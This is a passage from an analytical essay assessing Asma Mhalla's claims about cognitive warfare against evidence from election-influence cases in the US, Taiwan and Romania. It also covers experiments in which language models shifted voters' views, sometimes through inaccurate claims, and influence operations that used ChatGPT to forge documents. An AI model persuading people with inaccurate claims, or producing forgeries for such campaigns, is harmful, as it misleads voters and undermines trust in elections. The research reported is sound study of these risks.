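There is a strong reply to the charge that Mhalla encourages militarisation, and much of it comes from her own work. She warns about cheap mass surveillance, and her book has sections on the exploitation of threats and the contortions of the rule of law. She also came to digital policy through the work of the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, who argued in *The Counterrevolution* (2018) that the United States had turned counterinsurgency methods on its own citizens. Someone with that background is unlikely to have overlooked the danger, and she uses "soldier" in her subtitle as a warning.

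The difficulty comes when Mhalla also uses "soldier" to describe the remedy. A minister who wanted to recruit citizens against "enemy narratives" could quote her last chapter and leave out the earlier ones. Mhalla could keep nearly all her practical advice, including the pause before sharing, and call the person who follows it a citizen.

### Seeing a war that isn't there

All of this assumes that someone can tell when a cognitive attack is taking place. Harbulot, Hardy and Moinet (2024), in *Postface : voir la guerre cognitive ?*, doubt that this is easy. They take cognitive warfare seriously. Their postface closes a special issue of the journal *Ingénierie cognitique* on the subject, and Harbulot directs the École de guerre économique, a Paris school devoted to economic warfare. They warn of false positives, in which analysts determined to find cognitive warfare in an opaque environment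 can easily believe they see it when the facts have other causes.

A successful cognitive warfare operation hides its author and purpose, so an analyst can explain missing evidence as a sign of the attacker's skill. Harbulot and his colleagues also discuss victims who refuse to see that someone has manipulated them. Such people surely exist, but the idea is dangerous when used carelessly. If an analyst treats evidence as proof of an attack, missing evidence as proof that the attack was well hidden, and the victim's denial as proof that it worked, then no observation could count against the diagnosis.

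Even a careful analyst will raise many false alarms if real operations are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 false stories go viral in a month and covert operations launched 20 of them. An analyst who recognises 18 of the 20, and wrongly suspects one in ten of the other 980, will flag 116 stories, 98 of them false alarms. Waiting for certainty can also do harm, particularly in the last days of an election campaign, but the analyst should at least say how uncertain the accusation is.

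This caution applies to Bansept's own study, in which he writes that disinformation campaigns in the Sahel contributed directly to France's withdrawal from Operation Barkhane, its campaign against jihadist groups there. Such campaigns existed, but people in Mali could also have resented a long foreign military presence without Russian propaganda. To know how much the propaganda mattered, an analyst would have to work out how much of the anger it created rather than exploited.

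Harbulot and colleagues want researchers to identify the actors and their intentions, and to reconstruct events from traces, much as historians and scholars of corruption and organised crime do. For Camille's video, that might mean finding the first account to post it, checking whether other accounts coordinated to post it at about the same time, and following any payments. Harbulot and his colleagues also criticise researchers who reduce the subject to illiberal states attacking democracies, and point to Western governments' claims before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction.

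Mhalla could reply that her thesis does not need a hidden enemy behind each post. She studies large political systems, and the system that rewards Camille's anger exists no matter who uploaded the video. This reply draws on her definition of technopolitics and avoids the false-positive problem almost entirely. But it also removes the opponent, which makes it hard to see why the situation is a war.

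Her advice to question the source and intention of content raises a smaller version of the same problem. Citizens who learn to look for manipulation may start to see it in every opinion they dislike. They would then be as suspicious and tired as Pappalardo's cognitive attacker would want, unless they are also willing to accept not knowing who made a video.

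## Since 2025: "Cyberpunk", election interference and AI persuasion

Seuil published Mhalla's next book, *Cyberpunk: Le nouveau système totalitaire* ("The New Totalitarian System"), in September 2025, eight months into Donald Trump's second term. In *Technopolitique* she had written about several rival states and their companies. In *Cyberpunk* she presents the alliance between American technology companies and the American executive as the main opponent in the cognitive war, and gives less attention to foreign manipulation.

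Mhalla still uses the terms Big Tech and Big State, but the balance between them has changed. In her 2022 essay on Starlink, she rejected the idea of "parallel states" because Washington kept the last word. Penguin Random House's English summary of the new book attributes to her the view that Big Tech "constitutes a parallel sovereignty". She had some reason to change her mind, since Musk had by then joined the executive branch to run the Department of Government Efficiency. But a company that serves a president poses a different danger from one that rivals him. Sautter and Cadou (2025), in *CYBERPUNK ET SI BEAU LIVRE*, describe the relationship between Trump and Musk as both connivance and competition, and the two men quarrelled in public in June 2025.

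In Mhalla's account, control works mostly through the infrastructure of platforms, cloud services and AI systems, and less through censorship and repression. Suppose a school system stores its files with one company and its pupils ask that company's AI assistant their questions. The company decides which answers come first, and leaving it would be expensive, so it does not have to forbid anything. Mhalla calls such systems cognitive infrastructures because they shape what people find thinkable.

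The other mechanism is saturation, which Sautter and Cadou consider the key word of the book. People receive so many images and messages that they never step back to sort and compare them. Mhalla writes that thinking used to mean doubting, formulating and criticising, and that "today, it's clicking". Disinformation becomes one link in a longer "cognitive value chain", and the forged ambulance video Camille saw matters less than the several hundred other things she saw that day, many of them true.

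This is close to Pappalardo's flood of contradictory stories, except that nobody has to intend it for Camille to be saturated. Saturation is much harder to test than the effect of a forgery. A researcher can count who saw a forgery, but almost everyone with a phone is saturated, which leaves hardly anyone to compare them with.

Mhalla now treats cognitive freedom, the idea that closed a chapter of her earlier book, as the line of resistance. Its first defences are journalism, the courts and the universities. She recommends that individuals break the addiction, slow down and meet other people in cafés, assemblies and free public courses. This programme is gentler than a citizen army and a human iron dome, although she still calls the love of liberty "the fight of the century".

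The book has sold more than 50,000 copies in France and divided its reviewers. Sautter and Cadou found it both annoying and indispensable, but complained that its short, crackling sentences imitate the spectacle it denounces. Rehlinger's review for the German daily taz, *Essay über digitale Unterwerfung* (2026), called it an eloquent manifesto. Tobias Becker, in Mladina's *Možgani na povodcu* (2026), could not quite decide whether it was a triumph or complete nonsense.

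### Pirić's review

Erika Pirić, who works at the EHESS in Paris, gives the most careful assessment of the book in *Cyberpunk* (Pirić, 2025), her review for a Croatian political science journal. She admires the book's range across political philosophy, media studies and the sociology of technology, and concludes that it is a useful introduction for beginners. She also thinks Mhalla identifies a shift that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze had predicted, from societies that discipline people inside institutions to societies that control them continuously.

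Pirić's main complaint is about Mhalla's terms. Mhalla relies on Hannah Arendt's theory of totalitarianism but never clearly connects it to present-day technology, so "totalitarian" remains more a metaphor than a category. She seems to use postmodern fascism, hypermodern fascism and neofascism as synonyms. She also merges the MAGA movement with accelerationism, which wants to speed capitalism up until the existing order breaks, and with neoreaction, an online current that would replace democracy with small, privately owned states. Pirić sees no criterion for telling these apart or for using them in political analysis.

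Mhalla compares the United States with historical fascism and finds three shared features: a fusion of party and state, a fascination with technology, and a feeling of collective humiliation. The fusion of party and state would be a serious finding if she could establish it, but many people fascinated by technology have never wanted a dictatorship. Without a rule for how much of each feature is enough, the comparison cannot settle whether the regime has changed.

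Pirić also finds the book too centred on America for the universal tendencies it is meant to describe. She thinks its pejorative vocabulary encourages a contest of "us" against "them", an objection Régnauld made to the previous book. She calls the book a suggestive narrative that is "not always verified", but partly excuses this because Mhalla is describing an order that is still taking shape. That excuse is reasonable for a forecast but weaker for claims about past elections.

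### The elections Mhalla writes about

Pirić's account of the book includes several such claims, among them that Musk supported the German far-right party AfD and appeared at one of its campaign rallies in January 2025, and that podcasters such as Joe Rogan and Lex Fridman helped spread MAGA ideology during the last US presidential campaign. All of this was done openly, so Rogan's listeners knew who they were listening to, and German voters could hold Musk's support against the AfD.

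Mhalla's newsletter has since moved further from the idea of an operation. In *WHAT IF THE FUTURE DOES NOT NEED YOU ?*, published on 20 September, Mhalla (2026) cites the AfD's 43.8% in the Saxony-Anhalt election two weeks earlier. She also cites polls putting Roberto Vannacci's new nationalist party in Italy at about 7.5% and Marine Le Pen at 34 to 36% in the first round of the French presidential election. She says she is not claiming that AI makes people vote for these parties. She suggests that the two are linked by a fear of having no place in the future, which warnings about AI intensify and nationalists answer with a promise to restore something.

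This is plausible, and more modest than a claim about manipulated brains, but so far it rests on things that happened in the same month. She cites a survey in which only 6% of French respondents expected the next generation to be better off, but a national figure cannot show whether the people who fear AI are the ones turning to Le Pen. That would require following the same voters over time. On 7 October Mhalla (2026), in *INTELLIGENCE ARTIFICIELLE*, complained that within a week the public debate had gone from discussing machines that might become uncontrollable to accepting the risk, which she called gaslighting. This is also a claim about what people come to regard as normal, and no election result could confirm it.

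Researchers can test the stronger claim, that influence operations sway citizens, provided they distinguish between what people saw, believed and did, and whether they still trusted the election.

### Russian accounts in 2016

The best-known test concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran false American accounts on Twitter before the 2016 US presidential election. Eady and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2023) combined repeated surveys of 1,496 Americans with data on posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds.

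Only 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian accounts, and strong Republicans were the most exposed. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from these accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

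This counts against Mhalla's claim as far as belief and behaviour are concerned. The people the accounts reached most largely agreed with them already. But the study covers only one platform and one operation, and leaves out the emails that Russian intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked. A sample of this size could also miss a very small effect, which might still matter in a close state. The study also did not measure trust in elections. Eady and colleagues suspect that the campaign may have done most harm there, by convincing Americans that it had worked.

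### The French army's note on Taiwan

Bettina Trabelsi (2023) reached a similar view in *La guerre cognitive*, a research note for the French army that does not represent its official position. She judged the usefulness of cognitive operations so far "relatively insignificant". She argues that armies plan them without considering how people process information. People with firm opinions readily accept information that fits those opinions and explain away the rest, while those with weak opinions are easier to persuade. Laboratory studies find that repetition makes a false statement seem more accurate, but the few studies of real exposure to disinformation have found limited consequences.

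Her main case is China's effort to influence Taiwan. Between 2017 and the end of 2020, the share of Taiwanese who expected China to attack if the island declared independence rose from 41.3% to 61.8%, so in one sense the intimidation worked. But support for independence even if it led to an attack also rose, from 26.3% to 37.8%. Propaganda praising China also largely failed in Taiwan, which has a free press and plenty of competing information.

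Trabelsi says propaganda against Taiwan's own government worked better, but her evidence for this is thinner. She cites a false story about the cause of a diplomat's death, which she says led to heavy losses for the ruling party in the 2018 local elections, and adds that half of the voters did not know the story was false when they voted. That figure measures belief, not how many of these voters would otherwise have supported the ruling party.

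### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist who campaigned almost entirely on social media, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. He took 23% of the vote, four points more than the pro-European Elena Lasconi. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the result. GZERO Media's *In historic first, an EU country annuls an election* reports that the court cited evidence of a TikTok campaign organised by an outside state, which most observers took to be Russia.

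*Undermining democracy* (2024), by BROD, a Bulgarian-Romanian group that monitors disinformation, uses declassified official documents to describe the campaign. Influencers carried paid political content without disclosing it, and someone appears to have exploited TikTok's algorithm systematically. Georgescu's content got more than 100 million views in two months. That is a large number for a country of about 19 million people, but it doesn't show how many people watched. The total could come from five million people watching 20 videos each or half a million watching 200.

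Who paid is still in dispute. Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing. Prosecutors charged Bogdan Peschir, a Romanian businessman, with "electronically bribing voters". They say he spent nearly $900,000 in ten months on TikTok gifts to more than 250 influencers, according to ChainCatcher, drawing on reporting by Bloomberg Businessweek. In the last 31 days, they allege, $381,000 of this went to accounts that supported Georgescu. Peschir, who spent about a month in detention, denies wrongdoing and says the authorities invented the story to justify the annulment.

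In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which was then in government and had its own candidate. The party said it had never meant to promote Georgescu. This account and the previous one could both be true, since they concern different payments, but neither establishes that Moscow paid.

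No one has shown that the campaign decided the result. VSquare, a network of investigative journalists in Central Europe, points out that neither the court nor the secret service documents addressed how the operation affected TikTok's algorithm or the vote. The court did not need to address this because unequal competition between the candidates was enough for an annulment. But a researcher who claims that TikTok influenced voters has to estimate what they would have done without it.

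The authorities barred Georgescu from standing in the rerun, and in May 2025 his ally George Simion won the first round with about 41% of the vote. Many Romanians evidently wanted such a candidate, with or without the original operation, though anger at the annulment may have brought Simion some of those votes. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won the second round on 18 May and became president. In September 2025 prosecutors indicted Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order after the annulment, a separate matter from the TikTok payments.

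The Romanian case is strongest as evidence about trust. Cangemi, Botan and Stancea (2025), in *Electoral Disinformation Ecosystems in Romania and Its Diaspora*, found stories about electoral fraud and national sovereignty circulating on X, TikTok and Facebook, including among Romanians in Italy. Radu (2025) recounts in *Which urgent tech lessons must the EU take from Romania's election?* that Telegram itself sent out a message alleging interference just before the decisive vote. Letting the earlier result stand might have rewarded an illegal campaign, but the court's decision to cancel it gave people who already believed that elections were rigged a real event to point to.

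### What AI persuasion experiments measure

Two large studies from December 2025 give much better evidence that a machine can change someone's mind. In *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models, covering 707 issues in all. The conversations typically lasted about nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

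Conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was about 40% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. Combining the most persuasive settings produced an average shift of about 16 points, and 26 among people who had initially disagreed. A month after ordinary GPT-4o conversations, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The reasons for these shifts don't fit Mhalla's argument well. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one point on average, which counts against her account of micro-targeting and Trabelsi's advice that armies should fit operations to the audience's cognitive profile. Training models further for persuasion and instructing them to pack in facts had a much larger effect. People shifted because they read a dense argument with some attention, which is nearly the opposite of saturation. Worryingly, the methods that made models more persuasive also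 tended to make them less accurate.

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Nature*, tested whether AI models could change voters' views of candidates in real elections. About two months before the 2024 US vote, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Part of the effect lasted more than a month. In Canada and Poland in 2025, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about ten points towards that candidate. In all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

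These results are strong evidence about belief and stated preference, but much weaker evidence about behaviour, because a person who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris will almost certainly still vote for Trump. They do not measure how many people would encounter such a chatbot outside the experiments, since the researchers recruited the participants, paid them and gave them the chatbot to use.

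A real campaign has to find its own audience. In an invented example, a campaign persuades 2% of an electorate of ten million to talk to a political chatbot, and 3% of those people change their vote. That makes 6,000 votes, or 0.06% of the electorate, which is enough to decide a very close contest but almost no others. People who agree to talk to the chatbot may also already like the candidate, and the opposing campaign can run its own. The calculation would change if millions of people regularly asked an assistant they already use whom to vote for, and the company behind it had tilted the answers. That danger is closer to the one described in *Cyberpunk* than to the threat from a foreign troll farm.

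### Operations with AI in 2026

The operations that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 looked little like these experiments. The Record's "OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT" (October 2026) reports that the company banned the accounts of two campaigns that used AI mainly to produce material. The Russian operators had set up a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge documents that they passed off as leaks. The centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for, so they are a better example of unwitting recruits than ordinary social media users are.

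Some of the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or recirculated nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention. All of this is evidence of reach, which was uneven. Publication doesn't show how many people read an article, and a denial shows only that an official noticed the claim. OpenAI can see what people do with ChatGPT, but it can't observe in the same way how readers respond to the results.

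VIGINUM identified four foreign digital operations during the campaign for France's March 2026 municipal elections. State and non-state actors were behind the operations, which VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, discussed in an interview with IRIS (2026). VIGINUM judges operations by behaviour, so it can expose one before anyone has measured its effect. That is useful for a warning before the 2027 presidential election, but it does not show how many voters any of the four operations reached or influenced.
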